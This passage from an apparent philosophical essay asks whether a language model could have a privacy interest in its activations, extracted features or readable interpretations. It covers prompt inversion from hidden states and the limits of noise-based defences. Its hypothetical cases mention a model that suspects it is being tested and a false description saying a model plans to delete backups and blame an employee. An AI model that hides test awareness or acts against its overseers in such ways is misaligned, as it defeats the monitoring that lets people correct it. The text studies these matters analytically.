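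UNESCO's approach covers the most, but one of its two categories depends on whether a model can have mental states. The activation and the weights would qualify as neural data because they reveal the network's activity and structure. The reply would qualify only as data that someone can use to infer a mental state, so a regulator would first have to decide whether "suspects" in Chalmers's thin sense describes a mental state at all.

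## Which layer an AI's privacy interest would attach to

If the model that manages the company's servers had a privacy interest, the company might harm that interest when it saves the model's activations, when it extracts features from them, when it reads a description of them, or only when it acts on what it has read. Philosophers disagree about which of the equivalent steps reduces a person's privacy. Most of their arguments concern diaries, surveillance and brain scans, so applying them to a language model is an extrapolation. Chalmers, however, briefly considers whether logging an AI system's thoughts could violate the system's right to privacy.

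Three invented cases help to separate the possible answers:

1. The company saves the activations from every conversation, and nobody ever opens the files.
2. Software extracts features from the activations and counts how often "deleting files" and "tests and evaluations" are active together. No person sees the features or the count.
3. An engineer reads a description according to which the model plans to delete the backups and blame an employee. The description is false, but the whole team believes it.

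### Activations: losing control of the record

The two most popular accounts of privacy give different answers to the first case. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, calls them the control account and the access account. On the control account, people lose privacy when they lose control over who can obtain information about them, while on the access account they lose it only when someone obtains the information.

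The difference became politically important in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting phone and internet data in bulk for analysts to search. The control account implies that the agencies invaded the privacy of everyone whose data they held, while the access account implies that they invaded the privacy only of people whose data an analyst had looked at.

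Macnish rejects the control account but treats the philosopher Julie Inness as its most thorough defender. In one of Inness's examples, a woman notices that someone is trying to listen to her conversation, so she drags her friend into a closet, and the eavesdropper hears nothing. Inness thinks the woman would still accuse him of invading her privacy, not merely of threatening it, because he has forced her to hide in a place she is entitled to control. A control theorist could say something similar about the server company. Once it has saved the activations, it can read them at any time, and the model has no way to hide them.

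Another argument for this layer draws on the philosopher Abel Wajnerman Paz, who has asked whether people's neural data are part of their minds. If they are, taking the data means taking something from the mind, even before anyone analyses it. This is hard to accept for an EEG file but easier for saved activations, because software that saves enough of them can load them back into the model and continue the computation where it stopped. A file of those activations is closer to a piece of the model's processing than to a measurement of it.

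Even an access theorist might find a reason to protect activations. Macnish accepts that privacy can concern spaces as well as information. A man who looks through a bedroom window intrudes even if the occupant is hiding under the bed and he learns nothing about her. Perhaps software that copies activations from a running model intrudes in the same way. But a bedroom matters to people partly because they can retreat to it, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a network when every layer runs on somebody else's computer.

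The main difficulty for the control account is that a model has never decided who could read the memory of the machine it runs on, whereas someone who loses a diary used to decide who could read it. A control theorist therefore has to say either that the model never had any privacy to lose, or that its interest lies in gaining control, as children gain control over their medical records when they grow up. The second reply is coherent, but it would require much more of a developer, who would have to give the model a power it has never had.

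The control account also risks counting too much as a loss of privacy. Software that runs language models routinely stores intermediate numbers for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. If holding a copy were enough for a loss of privacy, one would occur with every new token. A defender could answer that only copies kept after the conversation count. Control theorists have made similar refinements for people, and some now hold that a merely threatened loss does not diminish privacy. But with that refinement, the account might not count the company's unopened files as a loss either.

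### Features: search without a reader

A year of raw activations is very hard to browse, but features make it searchable. Chalmers describes feature logging, in which researchers connect a sparse autoencoder to a model while it answers questions as usual, and record the active features at every token. With about 100 active features per token, a page of 500 tokens would produce a log of 50,000 entries. Staff could then find every conversation in which a chosen label appeared, without reading any of the others.

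The argument for placing the interest here is that privacy often depends on how hard it is to look. A town's paper court records and a searchable database of them may contain the same facts, but a curious neighbour is far more likely to consult the database. A probe can already search activations for one label researchers chose in advance. With a feature log, software can run thousands of such searches on every conversation at once, without further training.

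Macnish's discussion of risk, which is about people, helps to explain why that matters. Macnish borrows a scheme from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff that classifies risky decisions by who stands to lose, who benefits and who decides. While people hold their own diaries, they fill all three roles. If a stranger finds a celebrity's diary, the celebrity still stands to lose from publication, but the stranger gets the money and makes the decision. Macnish notes that this arrangement is often the most troubling of the five in the scheme, because the person deciding has an incentive to take risks that fall on someone else.

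A developer would always be in the stranger's position towards a model with a privacy interest, because it decides whether to look and benefits from what it finds. Extracting features makes looking easier and therefore more likely. This is a good reason for a company to restrict feature logs more tightly than raw activations. It is a weaker reason to say that the model has already lost privacy, since extraction only raises the risk of a loss. The features answer also requires the premise that a search by software is a kind of looking, which the second case tests.

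### Readable interpretations: when somebody understands

Macnish's main argument for the access account uses the example of a diary left in a coffee shop. Its owner comes back after 30 minutes and finds it on the table of a stranger, who says she picked it up to keep it safe and has not opened it. The owner had no control over the diary for half an hour, yet he seems to have lost no privacy. If she had read it out of curiosity and handed it back without a word, he would have lost some, even if nothing else came of it.

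One explanation is that the curious stranger has learned something. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, discusses the epistemic account, on which having privacy about a fact means that others do not know it or have similar access to it. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, add that the observer must be able to attach meaning to what they see. A person at home may feel slightly self-conscious when the neighbour's cat looks in, but the cat does not threaten their privacy in the way the neighbour would.

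Elliott and Soifer trace this to the fact that people care how others perceive them. Someone who wants to seem witty chooses which remarks to make, watches whether anyone laughs, and may learn that they are less witty than they had hoped. People shape the impressions they make and find out who they are by deciding what to reveal to whom, and an observer who forms no impressions cannot interfere with that process.

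If an AI system had a privacy interest, the interest would most naturally attach to readable interpretations. Staff can form a view of the model from a sentence about what it suspects or intends, but not from 8,000 numbers.

Chalmers's remark fits this layer best, because a thought log is written for people to read. Chalmers thinks that logging human beings' thoughts without their consent violates their privacy rights. Future AI systems might be conscious and "fully reflective rational agents", and would then arguably have moral status and rights like those of humans. In that case, Chalmers considers it "not out of the question" that thought logging would violate their privacy. Chalmers adds that people would have to weigh any such violation against the benefits of logging, such as preventing an AI from causing harm, but does not propose how.

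A readable log raises a privacy interest only if it is about a being that has an interest in what others know about it. Readability alone is not enough, since reading a log of the goals that Chalmers attributes to a thermostat would wrong nobody.

Self-knowledge poses another difficulty. On Elliott and Soifer's account, people can manage their image only because they usually know more about themselves than others do. They argue that we could have no privacy if everyone around us already knew everything about us. A language model may not have much of this advantage, since even its written reasoning can misstate what led to its answer. If a model cannot tell what its activations contain, it is not choosing to keep those contents private.

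This weakens the argument from self-presentation but does not defeat every version of the answer. People can have a privacy interest in facts about themselves that they do not know. Someone who has never taken a genetic test would still object to a neighbour finding out their risk of dementia, and would object even more if the neighbour found out before they did.

### Use: what the company does to the model

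Most of the bad things that could happen to a model because of its activations would happen at the last step, when the company acts on a description of them. The company might retrain the model, delete it, or design a test that it is less likely to recognise. A description has none of these effects if nobody reads it, or if an engineer reads it and forgets it.

Elliott and Soifer make a similar point about people. They distinguish an interest in "privacy per se" from what they call security interests, which others damage by using information, for instance to steal from a bank account or refuse a loan. They believe people who worry about AI and privacy are usually worried about security. Horiuchi's proposal for human data likewise sets duties for use that are separate from those for the input and the attribution. Applied to AI, this approach would attach the interest to any use of information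 that disadvantages the model, whichever layer the information came from.

The best counterexample to the use answer is the philosopher Tony Doyle's "perfect voyeur", who secretly watches someone and never acts on what he learns. His victim suffers no further harm, but Elliott and Soifer think he has violated the victim's privacy. Suppose the server company's engineers read the model's descriptions aloud at lunch because they find them funny, and never change anything as a result. If the model had the same kind of stake in privacy as a person, the use answer would fail to explain what was wrong with that.

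Some uses might also benefit the model. If an AI system could suffer, an engineer might discover the suffering by reading a description and then change whatever was causing it. The use answer allows this because it objects only to harmful uses. The other answers have to treat the reading as a loss of privacy that is outweighed by the benefit to the model's welfare, much as people accept a doctor's questions.

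### No layer at all

Chalmers reports that few people think current AI systems have any privacy rights. The standard view is that these systems are not conscious and have no moral status. If so, the company can save, search and read whatever it likes without wronging the model, and only the users' privacy is at stake. Chalmers compares logging an AI system while someone uses it to monitoring private conversations or a journal.

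This answer is compatible with all the others, since they only concern where an interest would attach if a system had one. A stronger version holds that even a conscious system might have no such interest. If Elliott and Soifer are right that privacy matters to people because they care how others see them, a conscious system that did not care would have no interest in privacy per se. The company could not settle the matter by asking the model, because a model trained on text in which people often say they mind being watched might write the same for that reason.

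Examining a system's internals might provide better evidence. Chalmers hopes interpretability methods will help determine whether AI systems have genuine mental states. He also imagines a future log of a system's conscious states, which would require a scientific theory of how computation gives rise to consciousness. Researchers might then have to read a system's internals to find out whether reading them could wrong it. A doctor who examines an unconscious patient for signs of awareness has a similar problem. Few people would say the doctor shouldn't look, though many would want the results kept confidential.

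### How the answers handle the three cases

The table assumes that the model has a privacy interest, except in the last row.

| Where the interest attaches | Activations saved, never read | Features scanned by software | False description believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Loss as soon as the company keeps a copy | Loss from the copy, whatever the scan finds | Loss from the copy, whatever the description claims |
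| Features | No loss yet | Loss | No loss, unless software also searched the features |
| Readable interpretations | No loss, but a higher risk | Depends on whether the software understands | No fact learned, but a damaged reputation |
| Use | No wrong | Wrong if the software acts against the model | Wrong once staff act against the model |
| None | Only users' privacy at stake | Only users' privacy at stake | Only users' privacy at stake |

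In the first case, the access account is more convincing about people's privacy, but the unopened files can still be harmful. Macnish argues that losing control of information can damage a person's security even when nobody reads it. A stranger who has not opened a politician's diary might pretend to have read it and demand £100,000. The politician has lost no privacy but is as frightened as if the stranger had read it. Similarly, prisoners who cannot tell whether a guard is watching will behave as if he is.

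Such harms depend on the victim knowing about the record. The server model cannot feel exposed or become more guarded unless someone tells it that the company saves its activations. It would still face the other problem Macnish identifies, the risk that someone will eventually read the files. Munch's title also suggests that the American agency "might have violated your right to privacy" without diminishing your privacy. If that can happen to people, an access theorist could accept that nobody has learned anything about the model and still object to the company keeping the files.

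In the second case, Elliott and Soifer would ask whether the scanning software is more like the neighbour or her cat. They argue that AI systems that profile people are like the cat, because they do not attach meaning to what they observe. Such a system can still harm someone's security, for example by lowering a credit rating, but no one has formed an unwanted impression. A program that counts two features is even less of an observer than the cat, so on their view the count does not reduce the model's privacy.

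That reasoning is much less secure when the subject is itself an AI system. Suppose the company replaces the counting program with a verbalizer, which is a copy of the model, and has a second copy read the descriptions and decide which conversations to flag. No human reader is involved. But if the model has an interest in how others perceive it, it must understand what perceiving someone involves, and it is hard to deny that a copy understands this too. The monitoring software is therefore also a possible reader. Automating the monitoring would protect the model's privacy only if the software were much simpler than the model.

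An exception is possible if the privacy interest rests on the capacity to suffer rather than on understanding. A cat, for example, can suffer without understanding a diary. But it is hard to see why a being with no grasp of what others think of it would have an interest in what they know about it, rather than only in what they do to it.

The false description in the third case is awkward for any view on which privacy is about information. The engineers have learned nothing true about the model's plans, so on the epistemic account the model has lost no privacy with respect to them. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, mentions that followers of the legal scholar William Prosser might count producing false beliefs about someone as violating that person's privacy, but finds the idea strange.

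A false description could still do as much harm as a true one, since the team might delete the model for a plan it never had. This resembles the case of the bluffing blackmailer, whose victim suffers although nobody has read the diary. It also damages the interest from which Elliott and Soifer derive privacy, because the engineers now have the kind of impression that a person would want to prevent. A person could deny the accusation and some colleagues might believe them, but the engineers could easily take the model's denial as further evidence of deceit.

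The wrong in the third case is therefore closer to defamation than to intrusion. It would help to have some way to challenge the description before anyone acts on it, such as asking a second team to test it against the model's behaviour. Stricter limits on storing activations would help much less, because the team could misread even a single activation that it kept only briefly.

### Whether a further conclusion is a further wrong

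All but the first and last answers assume that a later step can wrong the model even if the earlier steps did not. Philosophers disagree about the corresponding assumption for people, which is that someone who permissibly holds information can violate a person's privacy by inferring something else from it.

*Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) begins with an app launched in 2014 by the British charity Samaritans. Samaritans Radar scanned the public tweets of people a user followed and alerted the user if someone's tweets suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. The charity did not ask or tell the people whose tweets were scanned. It argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Following an outcry, it withdrew the app nine days after launch.

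The charity's argument follows one that Rumbold and Wilson find in the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. On this view, people who make information public, even by accident, waive their right to privacy over it and presumably over whatever others can infer from it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. Someone who leaves the keys in a car has made it easy to steal but has not given it away. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA on the internet to encourage donations to research, without realising that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. Rumbold and Wilson think that a researcher who works this out and goes to the newspapers violates her right to privacy, although she published the data herself.

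Mainz defends the opposite view, the Inference Principle, under which anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith does not know that dialysis patients have kidneys that do not work properly, and would not want Tom to know this about him. Tom infers it anyway, and seems to do nothing wrong. The principle also covers inferences made by machine. If Jones boasts to a neighbour about his pickup truck, the neighbour may use a model trained on legitimately obtained data to predict that Jones votes Republican.

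The argument for the principle takes its form from Robert Nozick's theory of justice, under which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. If Tom obtained each piece of information legitimately and only combined them, it is hard to say when he wronged Smith. Mainz adds that merely having a thought does not seem to be something that can violate a right. On whether someone can waive a right unintentionally, Mainz cites Munch's observation that on some accounts consent is an act of communication, and people can communicate something they did not intend.

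According to Mainz, Munch has also defended an opposing "symmetry thesis". If looking into someone's safe with an X-ray device violates their privacy, then inferring its contents from statistics can be just as objectionable. Mainz replies that the two cases differ in how the evidence was obtained.

For people, the two sides disagree more about private conclusions than about publicity. Much of the feeling that the researcher wronged Annabel comes from his going to the newspapers, and Mainz's principle, as stated, is only about making inferences. Rumbold and Wilson's own variation, in which Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and deduces her condition from her stories, is harder for them to handle. They accept that Holmes infringes her right merely by trying to work out her condition, if he knows she wants to keep it private. Mainz considers this a serious problem for their view, and most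 people would not think a perceptive guest had infringed anyone's rights.

For an AI system, the dispute determines how much the first layer matters morally. If the Inference Principle is right and the server company legitimately holds the activations, then extracting features and writing descriptions cannot violate the model's right to privacy, however revealing the results. Any violation could occur only when the company obtained the activations.

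It is unclear whether the company obtained the activations legitimately, because the model did not choose to disclose them, whereas Smith and Jones chose to speak. The company could reply that it cannot run the model without computing the activations, but that justifies computing them, not keeping them for a year. Mainz deliberately leaves open what makes it legitimate to hold the information in the first place, so the principle does not settle this question for people or for models.

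Mainz also suggests that the principle may not apply if Tom asks about the dialysis because he knows what he can infer from the answer and knows that Smith is unaware of this. Tom would then have obtained the information by deception. Developers do something comparable when they put a model in an invented emergency to find out what its activations reveal. If the model had a right to privacy, even a defender of the Inference Principle might say that the developers had violated that right.

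If Rumbold and Wilson are right instead, each new conclusion about someone could be a separate privacy violation, so readable interpretations would need their own protection. But their account protects only what someone wants to keep private. The signs of test awareness that Claude never mentioned would not be enough, because not mentioning something is different from wanting to hide it. People leave most of their thoughts unsaid and would not mind others knowing most of those. Showing that an interpretation had violated a model's privacy on this account would require evidence that the model wanted to conceal the content, and the most direct way to look for that evidence would be to produce another interpretation.

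### Reading minds from behaviour

A more general objection applies to every answer that treats learning about a mind as a wrong. In *Neuroscience, Mind Reading and Mental Privacy*, Ryberg (2016) points out that people read each other's minds constantly. They notice that a colleague is nervous or a friend is lying, whether or not that person wants them to, and nobody thinks this violates a right. Anyone who believes that brain scanning violates a right to mental privacy therefore has to identify a morally relevant difference between scanning and everyday mind reading.

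The same challenge arises for the server model. An employee does nothing wrong by reading the model's question "Before I delete anything, is there another copy?" and concluding that the model is being cautious. Anyone who objects to drawing the same conclusion from an activation has to explain why that would be wrong.

Ryberg considers four possible differences and rejects them all:

- Directness: a scan seems to go straight to the mind, but it also reaches conclusions indirectly, through a chain of technology and theory.
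- Reliability: no method is infallible, and ordinary observation can be very reliable. Anyone who has just watched a man eat a biscuit can tell that he is lying when he denies it.
- Control: people cannot always control what their faces reveal, since they blush and tremble. They have some control over a scan, because they can ruin it by moving their tongue or decide to think about something else.
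- Amount: scans might reveal more, but any limit would be arbitrary. It would be odd if two minutes of mind reading were permissible and two and a half minutes violated a right.

The reply about directness applies well to language models, because a verbalizer also adds steps between the activation and the conclusion. The reply about reliability also applies well, but the reply about control does not. A model cannot spoil the copy by moving, and it has little control over what it thinks about, because whoever runs it chooses the text it processes. The gap between reading a model's output and reading its activations is therefore wider than the gap between watching a face and scanning a brain. But if it is permissible to notice that someone is blushing, lack of control alone cannot make an observation wrong.

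The objection about amount is less persuasive for both people and models. Driving past a school at 100 miles an hour is more dangerous than driving past at 20, even though any exact speed limit is arbitrary. Similarly, there is a real difference between one employee's impression of one reply and a searchable record of every attitude a system has had for a year, even if nobody can say exactly how many entries would be too many.

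Rumbold and Wilson's account contains another answer, although they were not replying to Ryberg. People cannot help drawing some conclusions. Someone who tastes a friend's coq au vin may know at once that the friend's claim to have spent the summer training as a chef is false. The taster could not avoid noticing this, so had no duty not to, but still has other duties, such as not telling everyone. Similarly, a considerate person who cannot help hearing the neighbours' loud and very personal argument will at least avoid following the details.

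This explains why most everyday mind reading is innocent. It also separates the employee, who has to read the reply to do the job, from an engineer who chooses to run a verbalizer on it. But the answer is incomplete, because people also study each other on purpose. Ryberg mentions watching a bus passenger who does not know she is being watched. Idly wondering what is on her mind seems harmless, even though the observer could have looked out of the window instead. Deliberate effort matters mainly when the observer has reason to think the other person would object.

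Ryberg's conclusion is also limited to a moral right that others may violate only for strong reasons. It leaves open whether reading someone's mind with a scanner is wrong on other grounds. Ryberg calls it indisputable that people often have a strong interest in keeping parts of their mental life to themselves. A privacy interest requires only that. The server company could therefore have a reason not to read its model's descriptions out of idle curiosity, but still be right to read them if it suspected the model was about to delete the only copy of the backups.

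## Whether stored activations already hold everything that could be read from them

Cathy Kipp wanted the law to protect brain recordings because later software may read more from them. The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose the server company keeps the activation from layer 40, a list of 8,000 numbers, and runs a better verbalizer on it two years later. Any information about the model's state in the new description either was in those numbers all along or came from somewhere else. The more of it the numbers already held, the stronger the case for protecting them before anyone has read them.

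### What a description can add

A theorem called the data processing inequality sets a limit: processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. To state this exactly, let S be a fact about the model's state, such as whether the model represents the request as a test. The entropy H(S) measures in bits how uncertain someone is about S, and is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(S|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once they know the activation, A. The difference is the mutual information:

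I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

If software computes a description, D, from the activation alone, then:

I(S; D) ≤ I(S; A)

The limit holds even if the software makes random choices, as a verbalizer does when it picks its words. The two sides are equal only if the description keeps everything the activation reveals about S.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model represents half of all requests as tests, and that a perfect reader of the activation could tell which half a request belongs to 90% of the time. For an even yes-or-no question, a reader who is right with probability p, whichever the true answer, has this many bits:

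1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 90% accuracy, the activation carries 0.53 bits. If a verbalizer misreports one activation in ten at random, its descriptions are right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and carry only 0.32 bits. A better verbalizer could recover all 0.53 bits, but none could get more from the activation alone. The model might not use any of that information in its reply.

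Someone reading an activation can be more accurate if they also have other information. For example, an engineer who has the rest of the conversation might be right 95% of the time, because the limit on accuracy then depends on both the activation and the conversation. The extra accuracy comes from the conversation, so a rule about activations would not control it.

The inequality gives the lowest layer some priority, because a company that keeps the activation can reproduce a description it has deleted. If it keeps only the description, it has usually lost some information permanently, unless it can get the activation back another way.

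### Information that nobody can use yet

The inequality does not account for the effort needed to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. By the standard measure, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they are almost worthless to anyone who cannot break the code.

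Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to V, the set of prediction methods available to an observer:

I_V(A → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|A)

Here H_V is the uncertainty left after using the best method in V. If V includes every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops the related idea that the same data can be random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power.

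An engineer looking at 8,000 unlabelled numbers gets almost no usable information about the model's state, but may get a substantial amount after a good verbalizer has processed them. This helps the case for protecting readable interpretations, because producing one changes what people can find out. It also helps the case for protecting activations, because people may learn more from the same file as V, the set of decoding methods available to them, grows.

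How much it helps the second case depends on how fast V is growing. Researchers could measure that growth by running each new generation of tools on the same archived activations. If newer tools stopped finding anything the older ones had missed, there would be less reason to guard old files against future software.

### Recovering the prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in almost every decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, two different prompts never produce the same activation at the last token of the final layer. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property injective. Many researchers had assumed that activations keep only part of the input, because several operations inside a language model discard information when considered separately.

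The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is smooth in a strong sense, the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that ordinary training, which starts from random weights, does not move a model into that set. Someone could still build an exception deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting numbers.

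They also looked for exceptions in real models, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. Among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, no two gave the same activation. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none matched.

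Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the activations at one layer for every token of the prompt:

1. It tries candidates for the first token, runs the model on each and compares the result with the first saved activation. Only the right token matches.
2. It keeps that token and tries candidates for the second position.
3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

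This works because each activation depends only on the current token and those before it. In the worst case, the algorithm tries the whole vocabulary at every position, but it uses the size and direction of the mismatch to choose promising candidates. With Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, it tried roughly 270 tokens per position, or about 0.21% of the vocabulary.

SIPIT recovered every token in every test. On GPT-2 Small, it was tested on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 10 of them random strings, and recovery took 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. The tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B used 50 prompts of 10 tokens each, with the models' weights rounded to four bits.

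The algorithm recovers only the input text. Given the message about backups, it would return "We need space. Last week's backups can go." It would not show whether the model suspected a test, intended to ask a question or was in any state resembling a belief or feeling. The employee wrote those words, so the privacy at stake is the employee's.

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue on that basis that companies should have the same data-protection duties for them as for the prompt itself. They contrast this with the argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerned training data, not the activations a model computes while someone is using it. Protecting the prompt is a good reason for a rule on stored activations today, whether or not models have interests.

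### How far the result reaches

One objection is that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that if someone can feed in arbitrary numbers instead of real tokens, very different inputs can give nearly the same output. The paper accepts that models are invertible once the inputs are restricted. People type tokens, so the restricted sense matters for their privacy.

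Rounding is a more practical limit, because the theorem treats activations as exact real numbers but computers store them in a fixed number of bits. An activation of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each has 131,072 bits, and identifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,255 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 7,700 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must produce the same activation. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, and two real documents might never produce the same one.

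von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested rounding on Llama 3 and Qwen models with prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. No two prompts shared an activation at normal precision or after rounding to eight bits. Rounding the activations to four bits produced a modest number of matches, mostly in the deepest layers. A company could not rely on this for privacy, because most prompts would still have an activation of their own.

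Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran SIPIT again on GPT-2 Small and recovered all 100 ten-token prompts. They also built a slower method that commits to each token only once, after a longer search. It recovered between 67% and 97.5% of prompts exactly, depending on how many candidates it checked. Most of its mistakes were on common words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so an imperfect attack may still expose the most sensitive words.

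All of these recovery tests used short prompts and required the weights. Someone who stole a company's activations but not its model could not use SIPIT on them. Nikolaou and colleagues also leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last activation alone, although their theorem implies that this activation contains the necessary information. A practical method for either case would strengthen the argument for strict rules on single saved activations.

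Adding random noise to activations before storing them is an obvious defence, and by the data processing inequality no later processing can restore the information the noise removes. But it is hard to keep the activations useful. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 settings for one common type of noise, measuring usefulness by how little the noise changed the model's predictions and privacy by how rarely an attacker could pick the right prompt from a large set. No setting was even moderately good at both.

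On Mistral 7B, noise that Bell concentrated in selected directions cut a simple attacker's success rate to 7%, compared with 93–95% for other noise that disturbed the model about as much. But an attacker who took the shape of the noise into account succeeded every time. A regulator who tested only the simple attack could therefore approve a defence that gives no protection against the second one.

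Bell got a better trade-off by training a model with a different architecture, though that model was somewhat worse at predicting text. If larger models of that kind worked well, a rule could require companies to store activations only in a form that hides the prompt. It would still be unclear whether the noise also hid what the model represented about the prompt, because Bell measured only how well inputs could be recovered.

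### Storing activations or computing them again

Complete activations take up a great deal of space. An open model with 80 layers of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes each, produces:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

That is about 1.3 megabytes per token. The table compares ways of storing a page of 500 tokens, assuming three bytes for each token's number in the vocabulary and 100 active features per token at six bytes per feature.

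| What the company keeps | Size for one page |
|---|---|
| The text, as token numbers | 1.5 kilobytes |
| Active features at one layer | 300 kilobytes |
| Activations at one layer | 8.2 megabytes |
| Activations at all 80 layers | 655 megabytes |

A service that handled a billion tokens a day would need 1.3 petabytes of storage a day to keep its activations, but only three gigabytes to keep the text. Companies therefore have a financial reason to save features or conclusions and discard the activations behind them. A rule that covered only stored activations would miss the records that companies are most likely to keep.

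They also have little need to store activations, because they can usually recompute them from the model's weights and the tokens it has processed. The model's own replies involve some randomness, but once the chosen words are in the transcript, nobody needs to repeat the random choices. Słowikowski and Majewski provide some evidence that the recomputed activations can be nearly exact. When they ran GPT-2 Small on the correct tokens, it reproduced the saved activations to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. After a wrong token, the accumulated error was about ten billion times larger.

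To recompute the activations, the company needs the same version of the weights and the whole transcript, including any hidden instructions and written reasoning. It also needs a record of any changes engineers made to the activations during the conversation. A developer that keeps good records can easily meet these conditions. Different hardware may round sums differently, which can produce small discrepancies.

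For anyone who has the weights, the transcript and the activations contain practically the same information. The transcript determines the activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the activations almost always determine the transcript. Deleting the activations protects very little if the company keeps the transcript and the weights, because it can regenerate the activation for the message about backups at any time and run a newer verbalizer on it.

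A deleted brain recording cannot be regenerated in this way. To record an employee's brain during last Tuesday's meeting again, a company would need the brain as it was on Tuesday and everything that reached it. Playing the employee a video of the meeting would only produce a new recording of someone who remembers the meeting. When Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Guido Girardi's data, the order could therefore make the data unrecoverable, whereas a similar order about a model's activations would not stop anyone who had the model and its input from recomputing them.

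An effective rule for models would have to limit regenerating activations as well as storing them. Deleting transcripts would do that and also protect users, but a company may need them to find out who deleted a file. Deleting the weights would affect every other user of the model. The least disruptive option is probably to restrict who may run interpretability tools on old conversations and for what purpose. For an open model, even this restriction would be hard to enforce, since anyone who has the transcript can download the weights.

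The answer would change if a model's activations could no longer be reproduced. A future system might adjust its weights during use or carry unsaved memory from one conversation to the next. Its activations would then depend on a history that the company could not reconstruct. A saved copy of them would be much more like a brain recording, and deleting it would matter much more.

### What no internal record contains

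Externalist philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If they are right, no internal record contains everything that determines what a thought is about. Chalmers summarises the best-known example, Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the oceans looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. When a person on Earth believes that there is water in the ocean, their double on Twin Earth has a belief about the other liquid, although nothing inside their heads accounts for the difference.

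Language can have the same effect as chemistry. *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* (Rainey, 2025) adapts an example from Tyler Burge in which Donald has gout and believes that he does not have arthritis. He is wrong because "arthritis" covers gout, but he would be right in a community that used the word more narrowly, even if he were physically the same. If such examples are sound, a perfect brain recording would not be enough to establish what Donald believes.

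The server model's activation could likewise be the same whether the backups were real or invented by a tester. If so, by the data processing inequality, no description computed from that activation alone could reveal which they were. Any confident statement in the description that the backups were real would have to come from outside knowledge or guesswork.

Chalmers suggests several replies. An interpreter could be given facts about the environment as well as internal facts. Alternatively, it could look only for "narrow content", the part of a thought's content that depends on internal states alone. Chalmers has argued that all mental states have narrow content as well as content that depends on the environment. A compromise is to replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". The corresponding report would be that the server model plans to delete whatever files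 the message refers to.

Narrow content seems to be enough for most of what privacy protects. If Donald secretly fears he has arthritis, a scan that revealed his fear would expose him just as much however his neighbours used the word "arthritis". Externalism is therefore a weak reason for leaving activations unprotected. Externalism matters more when a thought concerns a particular person. An activation might represent the user as dishonest, but only a log of who was typing would connect that to a particular employee. Keeping the log separate from the activations would give the employee some protection, provided no single manager could open both.

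Another form of externalism would extend protection beyond activations. Rainey describes Andy Clark and David Chalmers's view that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if they rely on it as they would on their own recall. Many AI agents keep notes in files and consult them later. If the server model listed the backups it considered unimportant in a file, the file would be part of its memory on this view. A rule limited to activations would not cover the file's contents until the model next read them.

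Rainey concludes that neurotechnology predicts mental states rather than literally reading them, but still wants the law to protect brain data. The predictions depend on that data, and they can reduce a person to a data stream and ignore their own perspective. This reasoning applies less well to a language model, because a developer can recompute deleted activations and keep making predictions.

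## Whether a readable description reports the model's state or the reader's guess

Protecting readable interpretations separately makes most sense if they contain information about the model that people could not get another way. Suppose a verbalizer writes that the server model suspects it is being tested. It may have found that suspicion in the activation, or it may have summarised the employee's message and guessed the rest. Research on this question has grown quickly since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their method in May 2026, and the results so far suggest that real descriptions combine the two.

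### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain scans. Horiuchi cites Poldrack's point that activity in a brain region does not prove that a particular mental process is taking place, because other processes may activate the same region. As with an attention score from EEG, the strength of the inference depends on how likely the process was to begin with. It also depends on how selective the region is. Bayes' rule combines the two:

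odds after the scan = odds before × P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

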